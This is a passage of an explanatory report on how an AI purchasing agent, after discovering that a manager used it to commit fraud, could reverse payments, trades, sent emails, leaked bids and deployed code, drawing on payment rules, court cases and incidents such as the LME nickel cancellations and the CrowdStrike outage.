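Much American payroll and bill payment goes through the automated clearing house, or ACH, which moves payments between banks in batches. A credit pushes money to the payee, and a debit pulls it from the payer. Nacha, the body that writes the network's rules, lets a sender reverse either kind, but only for certain errors. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* lists duplicates, wrong payees, wrong amounts, debits dated too early, credits dated too late, and some payments to departing employees. The reversal must reach the payee's bank within five banking days of the original settlement. Stockman Bank's *Reversals* adds that the sender must act within 24 hours of discovering the error and reverse the full amount. The payee must receive notice but doesn't have to agree.

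An ACH reversal may not recover the money. Increase's *ACH Reversals* explains that a reversal is an ordinary transfer in the opposite direction, which the other bank can return like any other. According to Stockman Bank, the payee's bank needn't process the reversal of a credit if it would overdraw the account or if the payee has closed the account. The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021) says that a customer who paid somebody twice, and whose reversal was returned for lack of funds, could try again, but only within the same five days. If a fraudster withdraws the money on the first day, every attempt can fail.

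Nacha's list of permitted reasons for a reversal also doesn't include discovering a fraud. If the agent had sent the $40,000 by ACH, it would have paid the intended payee the intended amount on the intended day. The payee's bank could return an improper reversal, within two banking days for a business account. Nacha can also impose penalties of up to $500,000 per occurrence for willful or reckless violations that involve at least 500 payments, or several payments worth $500,000 in total. One mistaken reversal would fall far below either threshold, but an agent that reversed every payment to every suspicious supplier might reach one of them.

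The proper way to reverse a payment is to have the sender's bank request its return, for any reason. From April 1, 2025, Nacha (2024) requires the payee's bank to answer such a request within ten banking days, with a decision or at least a status report. But the payee's bank doesn't have to return the money, and ten banking days is plenty of time to empty an account.

### Wires before and after acceptance

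A wire is a chain of instructions. The company instructs its bank, which may instruct another bank, until the order reaches the bank that holds the payee's account. In the United States, section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law adopted by the states, governs attempts to cancel one. In New York's version, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), the sender's position gets worse at each stage:

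- Before a bank accepts the order, the sender can cancel it for any reason. The notice must pass any agreed security check and give the bank a reasonable chance to act.
- After the sender's bank or an intermediary accepts it, that bank must agree to the cancellation, unless the rules of the transfer system make its agreement unnecessary. It must also cancel the order it has passed on.
- After the payee's bank accepts it, the sender also needs a ground. Either nobody authorized the payment, or the sender made a mistake that produced a duplicate, paid somebody who wasn't entitled to the money, or paid too much.

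If a cancellation succeeds at the last stage, the payee's bank can recover the money from the payee as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. If a bank agrees to cancel a payment order after accepting it, the sender must cover the bank's losses and expenses, including legal fees, even if the cancellation fails, unless the two have agreed otherwise. LexisNexis' *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (2019) calls these rules "quite bank-friendly". It is a follow-up to an article about a law firm that a hacker tricked into wiring $580,000.

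The shell company presumably wasn't entitled to the money, but the statute also requires a mistake by the sender, and the manager knew exactly whom he was paying. A court might have to decide whether his knowledge counts as the purchasing company's. Even if the company won that argument, it would still need the bank's agreement.

An accidental duplicate would be much easier to cancel. If a network fault had sent the same wire twice, the company would have a clear ground for cancelling the second wire, but its legal basis for cancelling the first would still be doubtful. Both the ACH rules and section 4A-211 are designed mainly for payments made in error, and the agent's payment contained no error.

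### Instant transfers

Instant transfers are accepted almost immediately. The two main American systems are FedNow, run by the Federal Reserve, and RTP, which belongs to The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks. Both work around the clock, deliver money within seconds and treat a completed payment as final, so an agent cannot cancel a transfer even a minute after sending it.

The sender's bank can still send a message asking for the money back. The payee's bank then decides whether to return it, and will usually want its customer's consent unless it has found its own error or has legal grounds to hold the money. If it suspects fraud, it may restrict the account while it investigates. The agent sent the $40,000 this way, so the company's best hope is that the shell company hasn't moved it yet.

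### How much money gets frozen in time

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026). For domestic transfers, the FBI counted 3,574 incidents and froze $507 million of $833 million, about 61%. These figures imply that the team froze a little over half of the money in the other transfers, which were presumably international.

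These rates cover only cases that reached the team, where somebody noticed the fraud and reported it while a freeze was still worth attempting. The rate for all fraudulent transfers is probably much lower. Freezing money also doesn't return it, since the banks may want protection from a lawsuit by the account holder, or a court may have to decide who owns the balance. The FBI advises victims to contact the sending bank as soon as they recognize the fraud, request a recall, and ask for a letter of indemnity, which is a promise to cover losses if the recall proves unjustified.

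An agent that discovers a fraud after three hours has an advantage over a person who finds it in the next month's accounts, but it loses that advantage if it spends hours retrying a cancellation command that is no longer available.

### Cryptocurrency and stablecoins

Bitcoin has no bank that a sender can ask to recall a payment. Until a transaction enters the blockchain, the shared public record of payments, the sender can try to replace it with another that offers a higher fee. Once the network has recorded the transaction, each further block of transactions makes it harder to reverse. Recipients often wait for six blocks, or about an hour, before treating a large payment as final. After that, only somebody with the recipient's private key can send the coins back. If the recipient moves them to an exchange, the exchange may be able to freeze the account, but the sender has to trace the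 coins there first.

Stablecoins are tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Circle and Tether, the two largest issuers, can freeze the tokens held at an address so that the holder can't move them. Tether can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order.

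A stablecoin payment can therefore be easier to recover than a bitcoin payment, even though it is just as final for the sender. But the issuer has to act before the thief exchanges the tokens for something the issuer doesn't control. The thief can do that in a minute, while a legal order takes much longer.

### Withdrawing an agent's permission to pay

The best time to stop a payment is before the agent makes it, and several companies have recently designed ways to give agents limited permission to pay. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Under AP2, the user signs a digital document, called a mandate, that sets out what the agent may buy and how it may pay. An open mandate sets limits, such as a budget or a list of approved sellers. Once the agent has chosen a purchase, it signs a closed mandate, which ties the permission to that transaction.

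Neither AP2's main specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, nor its companion, *Agent Authorization*, includes a procedure for cancelling a mandate that the user has already signed. The main specification instead recommends giving open mandates the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task. The example mandate in *Agent Authorization* lasts one hour.

The agent itself is in a better position to withdraw, because an open mandate names the agent's cryptographic key and only the holder of that key can turn it into a closed mandate. An honest agent can make an unused open mandate worthless by refusing to sign. This protection fails if another copy of the agent has the same key, or if someone restores the agent to a state from before it discovered the fraud.

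Once the agent has sent a closed mandate, someone else has to stop the payment. In a passage about agents that try to use one mandate for several purchases, AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* lets payment providers and card networks invalidate payment tokens they have already issued. AP2 has no general rule requiring them to do this when an agent reports fraud. After the payment, the ordinary rules for cards or transfers apply. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says the initial version supports cards and similar methods, with real-time bank transfers planned. The lack of a procedure for withdrawing a closed mandate will matter more when agents use AP2 for payments that can't be charged back.

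AP2 also keeps signed mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes. In the purchasing case, that evidence might work against the company. It would correctly show that a user with the right credentials approved the payment, but the company's complaint is about why he approved it.

Stripe, a payment company, describes shared payment tokens in *Process payment credentials from an agent*. Each token lets one seller charge up to a set amount before a set time. The agent can revoke a token at any time, and the seller then can't use it to create a payment. If the seller has already used the token, refunds work as they would for any other payment. Under Stripe's *Orchestrated Commerce Agreements API* (2026), either side can also end the agreement that lets an agent and a seller exchange these tokens.

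Other proposals allow much longer permissions. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft format for recording what a user has authorized, gives an agent acting alone a mandate that lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, although the agent's final payment document lasts only about five minutes. Waiting for a 30-day mandate to expire is a poor substitute for being able to revoke it.

The standards are still changing. Groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, are continuing work on AP2, and the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists revocation among its aims for letting agents sign in on a user's behalf. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, published a draft in 2026 for a shared record of what a consumer has authorized. Participants could consult and manage the record before, during and after a transaction. If it also showed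 when a consumer withdrew authorization, a seller's bank could see this before processing the next charge.

### The $8,000 and the $40,000

The purchasing agent should deal with the $40,000 first. The shell company can empty its account in minutes, while the agent's company will probably have weeks to dispute the card payment.

To recover the transfer, the company has to get its bank to contact the shell company's bank, ask for a return and request a hold on the account. The company should also report the fraud to the FBI. If the money is still there, the company may recover all of it, though perhaps only after signing an indemnity or going to court. If the shell company has sent $35,000 overseas, a hold on its account will freeze the remaining $5,000. The company can still sue the manager and the shell company for the rest.

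For the card payment, the company can ask the issuer to block further charges and open a dispute. The shell company's balance matters much less here, because its bank is liable for a successful chargeback. The dispute could still fail, depending on its grounds. The company would have a fairly strong case if it was invoiced for desks that never existed, but a weak one if real desks were delivered at an inflated price.

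So the $8,000 may be recovered even if the shell company that received it has no money left, and the $40,000 may be lost even though everyone agrees it was stolen.

Once the shell company has received either sum, that theft is complete, so recovering the money is repair rather than withdrawal. But if the shell company has an authorization for the $8,000 card payment and hasn't captured the money, releasing the authorization would stop the money from reaching it, which looks much more like withdrawal. Freezing the $40,000 could also count as withdrawal from a later crime, such as laundering the money, if the agent's payment would otherwise help with that crime too.

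### Cancelling, annulling and offsetting a trade

In step 4, the agent sold 1,000 fund units at $50 each. Suppose the fund trades on a stock exchange. Until the exchange matched the order with a buyer, the agent could have told its broker to cancel it without undoing another trader's completed deal. If the exchange had already matched 600 units, cancelling would have stopped only the sale of the other 400.

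After a match, the buyer has rights of their own. American exchanges can annul a trade that is "clearly erroneous", meaning it has an obvious error in a term such as the price, the quantity or the identity of the security. An exchange member, such as a broker, normally has to request a review within 30 minutes. The exchange typically compares the trade's price with a reference price, such as the last sale before the disputed one, and acts only if the gap is large enough.

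The agent sold the units at the market price, in the quantity it intended. If it had instead misplaced a decimal point and sold them at $5, its broker might have got the trade annulled. The manager's reason for selling was unlawful, but it wasn't part of the terms of the trade, and the buyer couldn't have known it. By the time the agent discovers the fraud, the price has risen to $51.50. If the exchange annulled the sale, it would take a $1,500 gain from the buyer, who did nothing wrong.

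If an exchange annulled trades because of the motives behind them, sellers could also abuse the rule by claiming a wrongful motive for any sale they regretted. No buyer could then be sure of keeping what they had bought.

The remaining option is an offsetting trade, in which the company buys 1,000 units from whoever is selling.

### The cancelled nickel trades

Exchanges sometimes cancel trades that both parties intended to make. On March 8, 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. The trades were worth $12 billion, according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. The fullest account of the LME's decision is the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (2024).

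Nickel for delivery in three months closed at $48,078 a tonne on March 7, after the steepest one-day rise in at least 20 years. The exchange normally rejects trades outside a set price range unless the traders confirm they are intentional. At around 4:49 a.m. on March 8, its staff suspended the range for nickel because trades outside it were clearly intentional. The price reached $101,365 shortly after 6 a.m. The exchange stopped trading at 8:15 and announced the cancellation at 12:05.

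The danger came from the margin calls that the clearing house, LME Clear, would have had to make. LME Clear stands between every buyer and seller and guarantees both sides. When prices move, it collects more security, called margin, from the exchange's members. At a nickel price of about $80,000, it would have had to collect $19.75 billion that morning, and it expected at least five members to default. It would then have had to buy nickel to close the positions of defaulting members who had bet on a fall, which would have pushed the price up further and could have caused more defaults.

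Executives discussed several ways to avoid this. They could let the trades stand but calculate margin from the previous day's closing price, which would have cut the call to $570 million. The head of LME Clear thought this would leave the clearing house with too little security. They could also adjust the prices of the trades, but that would bind people to deals they might never have made, so cancellation was the remaining option.

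Nobody at the meeting thought it was possible to identify when trading had become disorderly. The exchange's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, therefore went back to the previous day's close, the "last known good state". This cancelled every trade since then, whether or not it was part of the problem, just as restoring a file from a snapshot erases every later change.

The hedge fund Elliott was one of the traders affected. In 2021 it had bought options to buy nickel at between $23,000 and $27,000 a tonne, and on the morning of March 8 it agreed to sell at far higher prices. By its own account, the cancellation cost it $456 million in profit.

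Elliott and another firm, Jane Street, went to court, but the High Court rejected both claims in *R (Elliott Associates LP & Ors) v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). Elliott appealed and lost. The exchange's rules allowed it to cancel any trade where it "considers it appropriate", and both sides accepted that this meant only in exceptional cases. Lord Justice Males called the price movement "a once in a generation event", Mining Weekly reported. Elliott wasn't a member of the exchange, but members have to bind their clients to the same rules.

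Elliott also argued that the exchange had interfered with its property, which human rights law protects. According to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, the appeal judges agreed that Elliott's rights under the trades were property. But they found that the exchange hadn't infringed those rights, because they had always been subject to its power to cancel. The London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review* records that the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025 and that three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases. Traders who stood to gain from the cancelled trades bore much of the cost of rescuing the market, without compensation.

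The power to annul trades belonged to the exchange, and the courts upheld its use because the whole market was in danger. A seller who wants to withdraw from a fraud has a very different reason. The sale of 1,000 fund units put no clearing house at risk, and the purchasing company would have little chance of persuading an exchange to cancel it.

### Buying back the fund units

Buying back 1,000 units at $51.50 each costs $51,500. The sale raised $50,000, so the company ends up with the same holding and $1,500 less, before fees. If the price had fallen to $49, it would have come out $1,000 ahead. Either way, the buyback is a second trade, probably with a different person, and the first still stands. If the original sale pushed the price down enough to trigger another investor's automatic sell order, the buyback doesn't return that investor's units.

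The company may not have the cash either. If the agent sold the units to fund the payments, only $2,000 of the $50,000 is left. A successful chargeback would raise that to $10,000, enough for 194 units. To buy back the rest, the company has to recover the $40,000 or find the money elsewhere.

Even a full buyback would not recover any money from the shell company. The sale helped the manager by turning an investment into cash he could spend, and the agent has since paid out nearly all of that cash. If the agent had discovered the fraud between steps 4 and 5, it could have neutralized this help by keeping the $50,000 in the company's account, without buying back any units. Three hours later, the buyback is an investment decision, which the company should base on whether it still wants to own the fund.

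## Sent messages and disclosed information

The shell company could give back the $40,000, but it would still know what its rivals bid even if it returned the email from step 6. Mail and chat services let users unsend, recall or delete messages, but these features only stop or remove copies, and most work for a limited time.

### Unsending, recalling and deleting

Gmail's "Undo Send" button works by delaying the message, which Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* calls a "delay send". After the user clicks Send, Gmail waits 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on a setting explained in Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, and clicking Undo during the wait cancels the message. This is a complete undo, because nobody has received anything. Once the wait ends, Gmail users cannot recall an email, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The purchasing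 agent discovers the fraud far too late to use the button.

Recall works on messages that have already arrived, provided the mail service still controls the recipient's mailbox. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* describes how this works in Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365:

1. The sender chooses to recall a message, and Outlook sends out a special recall request.
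2. Exchange intercepts the request and tries to delete the original permanently from each recipient's mailbox.
3. If a deletion fails, Exchange keeps trying for up to 24 hours.
4. The sender receives a link to a report on each recipient.

When a sender recalls a message, Exchange by default deletes it even if the recipient has read it, although a notice in Outlook still says otherwise. Senders can recall messages up to a year old, and administrators can change that limit to anything from five minutes to ten years, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024). Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall* reported that Microsoft put the success rate at 90%. But recall doesn't delete copies that a recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule. If the recipient's mailbox is under a legal hold, lawyers can still find the recalled message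 there.

An agent could easily misread the result of a recall. The delivery log that administrators use lists every finished recall as "Failed", even if it worked, because Exchange discards the request either way. The true result is in a separate detail field.

Until recently, Exchange Online could recall messages only within one organization. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that recall would work between organizations from mid-August. The feature is off by default, so the recipient's administrators have to turn it on and add the sender's organization to a trusted list. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) points out that senders still can't recall messages sent to Gmail or Proton addresses.

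Unsending chat messages has similar limits. Apple lets people unsend a message within two minutes of sending it, but the original stays on the recipient's device if its software is too old. WhatsApp users have about two days to delete a message for everyone, and the recipient sees a notice that it was deleted, according to Pocket-lint.

In Gmail's confidential mode, the sender can cut off access to a message at any time, and the recipient has no option to forward, copy, print or download it. But the sender has to choose this mode before sending, and Google's *Send & open confidential emails* warns that recipients can still take screenshots or photos.

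### Four ways a message can help

Deleting a message after someone has read it can be worse than leaving it in place. Microsoft Exchange normally deletes the message without telling the recipient, who remembers what it said and has no reason to doubt it. Sending a second message is often more useful than deleting the first, depending on how the first one helped.

Suppose the purchasing agent encouraged the shell company's director by saying it expected to order many more desks next year. The agent can countermand that encouragement, as the Model Penal Code's drafters suggested, with a clear message that there will be no more orders. The director has to read the message in time, because an unread message is no more effective than Formella's silent exit.

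An instruction can be cancelled until somebody carries it out. If the agent told the warehouse to accept five deliveries from the shell company without inspection, and three have arrived, a new message can still stop the other two. The new message has to reach everyone who received the instruction, including the night shift if somebody passed the instruction on to them. The warehouse staff also have to accept that the agent can overrule the instruction, and they may ask the manager if the original was in his name.

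A false statement needs a correction that identifies the error. For example, the agent may have told the accounts department, in good faith, that the supplier was independent. Microsoft Exchange can replace the old email with a new one, but a clerk who read the old one may not notice the difference. If the clerk has already approved an invoice, a clear correction gives her a reason to look at it again, but somebody still has to cancel the approval.

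A second message can't make the recipient forget information, but the company can sometimes change the facts so that the information is no longer true or useful. Changing a leaked password or replacing an exposed key makes the old one useless. If the agent told a thief that a shipment of laptops would leave on Tuesday, the company can move it to Thursday and keep the new date from anyone who might leak it. Some facts, such as a furniture maker's costs, are harder to change quickly.

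### Making leaked prices useless

US government agencies have dealt with leaked prices many times. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) rules on complaints about federal tenders, and several of its decisions concern spreadsheets with a competitor's prices in hidden sheets.

Deleting disclosed information can be enough if nobody has seen it. In GAO's *Propel Solutions, LLC* (2026), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had sent firms a spreadsheet with the current contractor's hourly rates in hidden sheets. The contractor noticed the next day, and the agency sent out a clean version. Three weeks later, it told all eight recipients to delete the original and asked who had opened the hidden sheets. All eight certified that they had destroyed the file, though one found more copies in its server's recycle bins the following day and deleted those too. Apart from the contractor's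 own side, the firms that planned to bid had never known the sheets existed. GAO let the tender continue because those firms could not have used prices they didn't know they had.

A competitor's assurances count for less once it may have read the disclosed information. In GAO's *Norfolk Shipbuilding & Drydock Corporation* (1992), the Navy had accidentally given a shipyard, Metro, a rival's confidential letter five days before final offers were due. The letter would have let Metro predict which prices the rival would change, in which direction and by roughly how much. Metro sealed the offer it had already prepared, offered a sworn statement that it hadn't changed it, and returned or destroyed its copies. But Metro had first indicated that there was only one photocopied set, and the Navy then learned of several. GAO upheld the Navy's decision to cancel the tender because nobody could confirm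 that the letter hadn't influenced Metro.

Issuing a new tender does little to undo a disclosure of prices if bidders must price the same things. In 2020, the Defense Information Systems Agency posted detailed prices charged by Inmarsat, a satellite company, on a public website. It removed the file the next day, but by then commercial sites that collect tender notices had probably copied it. The agency then revised the list of services bidders had to price, renaming some items, increasing some quantities and splitting one item into two. In *Inmarsat Government, Inc* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found most of these changes minor or cosmetic. Rivals could scale Inmarsat's old prices up to the new quantities, and the agency planned to add the two split items back together. The exception was one item for which the agency would supply a fixed figure itself, so knowing Inmarsat's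 price no longer helped anyone. GAO told the agency to cancel the tender or revise it substantially.

GAO ruled differently on Inmarsat's prices for satellite bandwidth, because the file revealed only a few of them and they dated from 2018, in a market where prices changed quickly. It has no fixed rule on how old a price must be before it stops being useful. Many of Inmarsat's other prices were also several years old, but the company was still charging them.

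Customs and Border Protection did more to repair a similar leak. It started a new tender and required the earlier bidders to swear in affidavits that nobody preparing their prices had seen the hidden sheets. It also reduced price's weight in the decision from about half to a third. In *Federal Missions Solutions, LLC* (2025), GAO accepted these measures but criticized the agency for never asking the recipients to delete the file. The official in charge had feared that asking would draw attention to the file, but GAO was unconvinced because he had already told the recipients about the leak.

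In most of these cases, the recipients hadn't asked for the information and wanted to stay in the competition, so they had a reason to cooperate. A shell company set up to defraud its customer would probably sign any certificate it was given.

### Returning privileged documents

American litigation has a formal procedure for taking information back. Before a trial, the two sides exchange relevant documents in a process called discovery. Each side can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, which are "privileged", but may hand one over by mistake when it has thousands of documents to check.

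Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*) lets the sender tell the recipient that a document is privileged and why. The recipient must then promptly return, destroy or set aside the document and any copies. It can't use or disclose the information until the claim is resolved, and it must take reasonable steps to retrieve anything it has passed on. If it disputes the claim, it can give the document to the judge under seal. The sender must keep the information in the meantime.

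A separate rule determines whether the mistake costs the sender the privilege. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in *Public Law 110–322* (2008), a disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency doesn't waive the privilege if it meets all three of these conditions:

- The disclosure was inadvertent.
- The holder of the privilege had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.
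- The holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error, including following Rule 26(b)(5)(B) where it applies.

These rules limit what the recipient may do with the document, but they can't make anyone forget it. A lawyer who has read in a memo that the other side's main witness is unsure of a date can't quote it in court, but she may still think of better questions to ask him. The U.S. Senate (2008) report said that the bill "merely modifies the consequences of inadvertent disclosure".

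The purchasing company couldn't use either rule to get the rival bids back. They are prices rather than legal advice, nobody disclosed them in a lawsuit, and the agent sent them on purpose, even though it didn't know what they were for. The procedure also depends on a judge who has power over both sides. A confidentiality agreement could impose similar duties on the shell company, but only if it had signed one, and the agreement wouldn't bind a friend to whom it forwarded the prices. (Rule 502 has the same limit. An agreement between the parties about waiver binds only them, unless a court makes it part of an order.)

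By the Model Penal Code's standard, a ban on using information doesn't make the help wholly ineffective if the recipient can secretly ignore it.

### The rival bids

Suppose the tender is for 200 desks and closes tomorrow. Two honest firms have bid $92,000 and $95,000. Without the email, the shell company would have bid $85,000 to be reasonably sure of winning. Now it can bid $91,900, still win, and collect an extra $6,900.

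| Response | Cost | What the shell company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Try to recall the email | A few minutes | All of its advantage, unless nobody has read or copied the email |
| Tell all bidders and invite new bids | A few days, and possible complaints from the rivals | A good estimate of the rivals' new bids |
| Start a fresh tender for a different contract | Weeks of delay, and new bids from everyone | A rough idea of the rivals' prices |
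| Exclude the shell company | An investigation, and one bidder fewer | Nothing it can use in this tender, unless it bids through another firm |

Recall is worth trying because it takes little effort. But it will work only if both companies use Microsoft 365 and the shell company has agreed to let this customer delete its mail. Even if it works, somebody may have already read the email, and the manager can send it again. The company should keep its own copy as evidence.

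Telling the bidders at least lets the honest firms protect themselves. The firm that bid $92,000 might come down to $90,000, but the shell company can guess that it won't go much lower.

The purchasing company could also show every bidder all the bids, so that the shell company no longer has an exclusive advantage. Arnold & Porter (2009), a law firm, lists comparable disclosures by competitors among the remedies in federal tenders. This would further harm the honest firms by revealing their prices to each other, and it is easy to get wrong. In GAO's *Protest Regarding Improper Disclosure of Information in Initial Proposals*, an agency disclosed both bidders' prices but didn't tell one of them that the other had reported a mistake and asked to lower its price substantially, so the uninformed bidder was still at a disadvantage.

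A fresh tender works better the more the contract changes. If the company orders 300 desks instead of 200, the shell company can scale $92,000 up to $138,000. If it asks for a different kind of desk, with installation and ten years of repairs, the old bids are much less useful as a guide. Giving price less weight would make them less useful still. But the honest firms would have to pay to prepare another bid because of a fraud they had no part in.

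Excluding the shell company deals with the problem more directly. The federal government's purchasing rules, the FAR, let agencies do this if a bidder has broken the law on bid information (*3.104-7 Violations or possible violations*). Agencies can also cancel the tender or, in some cases, rescind an awarded contract and recover the money. A private company is usually freer to choose its suppliers. If it excludes the shell company and takes the manager off the tender, it may be able to keep the two honest bids and buy the desks for $92,000. It should first ask both firms whether they have seen any leaked prices, and check whether either has links to the manager.

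The agent can try to recall the email itself, but it will probably need the purchasing department for everything else, so it should tell the department about the leak before the tender closes. If the department excludes the shell company in time, the email can no longer help the company win this contract. The prices may still help the company bid against the same two firms for another customer's contract, until those firms change them.

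## Deployed code

If the approval script from step 7 runs on the purchasing company's own servers, the agent can probably stop it within minutes, but the approvals the script has already given will stay in the database.

### Rolling back a release

A large business system usually runs on several servers behind a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests. To release a new version, engineers can start it on a second set of servers while the old version keeps running on the first, then point the load balancer at the second set. If something goes wrong, they can quickly point it back because the old version is still running. Once they have shut down the old servers, they have to reinstall the old version to roll back.

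In a staged release, engineers first install the new version on a few machines, called canaries. They watch the canaries for crashes and slow responses, and extend the release in steps if all is well. If a fault appears when 50 of 5,000 machines have the new version, engineers only have to roll back those 50.

A feature switch is a setting that a program checks before it runs a particular piece of code. Turning the switch off makes the program skip that code without anyone having to install anything. But the switch affects only code that checks it. If an approval script has already passed a list of invoices to a payment program that doesn't check the switch, the payment program will still pay them.

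Staged releases are good at catching bugs, but the approval script had none, so every canary would have looked healthy.

### What remains after the old version returns

The old and new versions of a program usually share one database, and the new version may need to change the database's structure. Suppose the old version of an invoicing program records who approved each invoice in a column called "approved_by", and the new version renames that column to "approver_id". After a rollback, the old version fails because it looks for a column that no longer exists. If the new version deleted a column, its contents are lost unless someone has a backup.

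Engineers can avoid this by spreading the change over several releases:

1. They add the new column and leave the old one in place.
2. They release a version that writes to both columns.
3. They copy the older entries into the new column.
4. They release a version that reads the new column but still writes to both.
5. They delete the old column once they are sure that nobody will need the old program again.

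Until the last step, the old program still works.

Records written by the new version can also cause trouble after a rollback. Suppose the old payment program pays every invoice that isn't marked "waiting", and the new version adds a second label, "on hold", for suspicious invoices. The old program has no rule for that label, so once restored it would pay those invoices. Engineers therefore have to check what the new version wrote before they bring the old one back.

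A program may also have sent emails, ordered goods or turned customers away while it ran, and a rollback reverses none of that.

### Reverting a commit and erasing it

Most companies keep their source code in Git. Reverting a commit in Git is a compensating transaction, because it adds a new commit that makes the opposite changes. If the agent's commit added 40 lines, the revert deletes them and keeps everyone else's later work, although a person may have to resolve conflicts if somebody has since edited those lines. Both commits stay in the history, so anyone with access can still read the 40 lines or put them back.

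Erasing a commit from the history is more disruptive. Git calculates each commit's identifier partly from the previous commit's identifier, so removing one commit changes the identifiers of all the later ones. Everyone with a copy of the project then has to switch to the new history. A colleague who doesn't know this can bring the erased commit back by merging an old copy. Erasing the commit also doesn't change copies outside the company.

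The approval script helps the manager only while it runs, so reverting it is enough if the company then deploys the reverted code. Reverting a commit that contains a password does very little, because anyone who reads the original commit can still use the password. The company should change the password before dealing with the history. In a fraud, the company also has a reason not to erase anything, because the history shows who added the script and when.

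### The approval script

Suppose the script checks every few minutes for waiting invoices from the shell company and marks them approved. By the time the agent discovers the fraud, the script has approved three invoices totaling $9,000, none of which has been paid.

The agent should stop the script before setting the three invoices back to "waiting", because otherwise the script would approve them again at its next check. The agent should also revert the script in Git. Many companies deploy automatically from Git, so if the agent deleted the script only from the server, the next deployment could put it back.

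Somebody then has to find and reverse the rest separately:

| What remains | Where to look | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Other copies of the script | Every server, and the list of scheduled jobs | Remove each one |
| The login the script used | Access settings | Revoke it |
| The three approvals | The invoice database | Withdraw them and record why |
| An approved invoice in tonight's payment batch | The payment system | Take it out before the batch goes to the bank |
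| Approval notices sent to the shell company | The outgoing mail log | Send a correction |
| Decisions that relied on the approvals | Budget reports and purchase records | Ask the people who made them |

The approvals are easy to find if the script had its own login. If it used the manager's, the database will list him as the approver of all three invoices, along with any he approved by hand. The agent would have to tell them apart by comparing the approval times with the script's log, if there is one.

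The notices matter because some lenders advance money against approved invoices. If the shell company has already borrowed $7,000 this way, withdrawing the approvals won't take that money away. If it hasn't, and the company withdraws all three approvals before paying, the shell company probably gains nothing from the script's help.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Withdrawing code gets harder when it runs on other people's computers, even if they all want it gone. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. It released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file reached an estimated 8.5 million devices. These were less than one percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping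 our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of them ran critical services.

The file required Falcon to check a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests missed the mismatch partly because they accepted anything in the 21st position.

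The withdrawal protected computers that hadn't yet received the file. Those that had could crash again before downloading the good version, because Falcon loads early when Windows starts. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised people to restart the computer to let it try to download the replacement, preferably over a cable, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If it crashed again, somebody had to start Windows in a limited recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Encrypted computers could also need a recovery key. For cloud servers, administrators could instead restore a snapshot from before 04:09, which would also have discarded anything the server had saved after the snapshot.

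By the evening of July 29, ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online. (The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was close to complete.)

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to data files like this one. The company has since started releasing those files in stages too, beginning with canary tests and then moving to increasingly large groups of machines, with a pause at each stage to collect data. If it had stopped this release after the first 1% of the affected machines, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

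Customers were desperate to remove this file, and most of the work was still manual. A shell company that had received a useful program from an agent could keep the program by turning off updates.

### Packages that others have copied

Programmers often publish code as packages, which other programs can include. npm is the main package registry for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, and crates.io for Rust. If a registry deletes a package, projects that depend on it can no longer install it from there, so the registries limit what owners can delete.

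On npm, an owner can delete a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the public registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Nobody can ever reuse a deleted package's name and version number together, which prevents anyone from putting different code under a version that people already trust. Rust Blog's *crates.io* (2025) announced a similar 72-hour window for crates. For older crates, Rust's *crates.io crate deletions* proposed requiring a single owner, no dependents on the registry and few downloads. Time and downloads roughly indicate how many people a deletion would hurt, and OpenSSF's *Package Deletion Policies* acknowledges that time is an imperfect measure.

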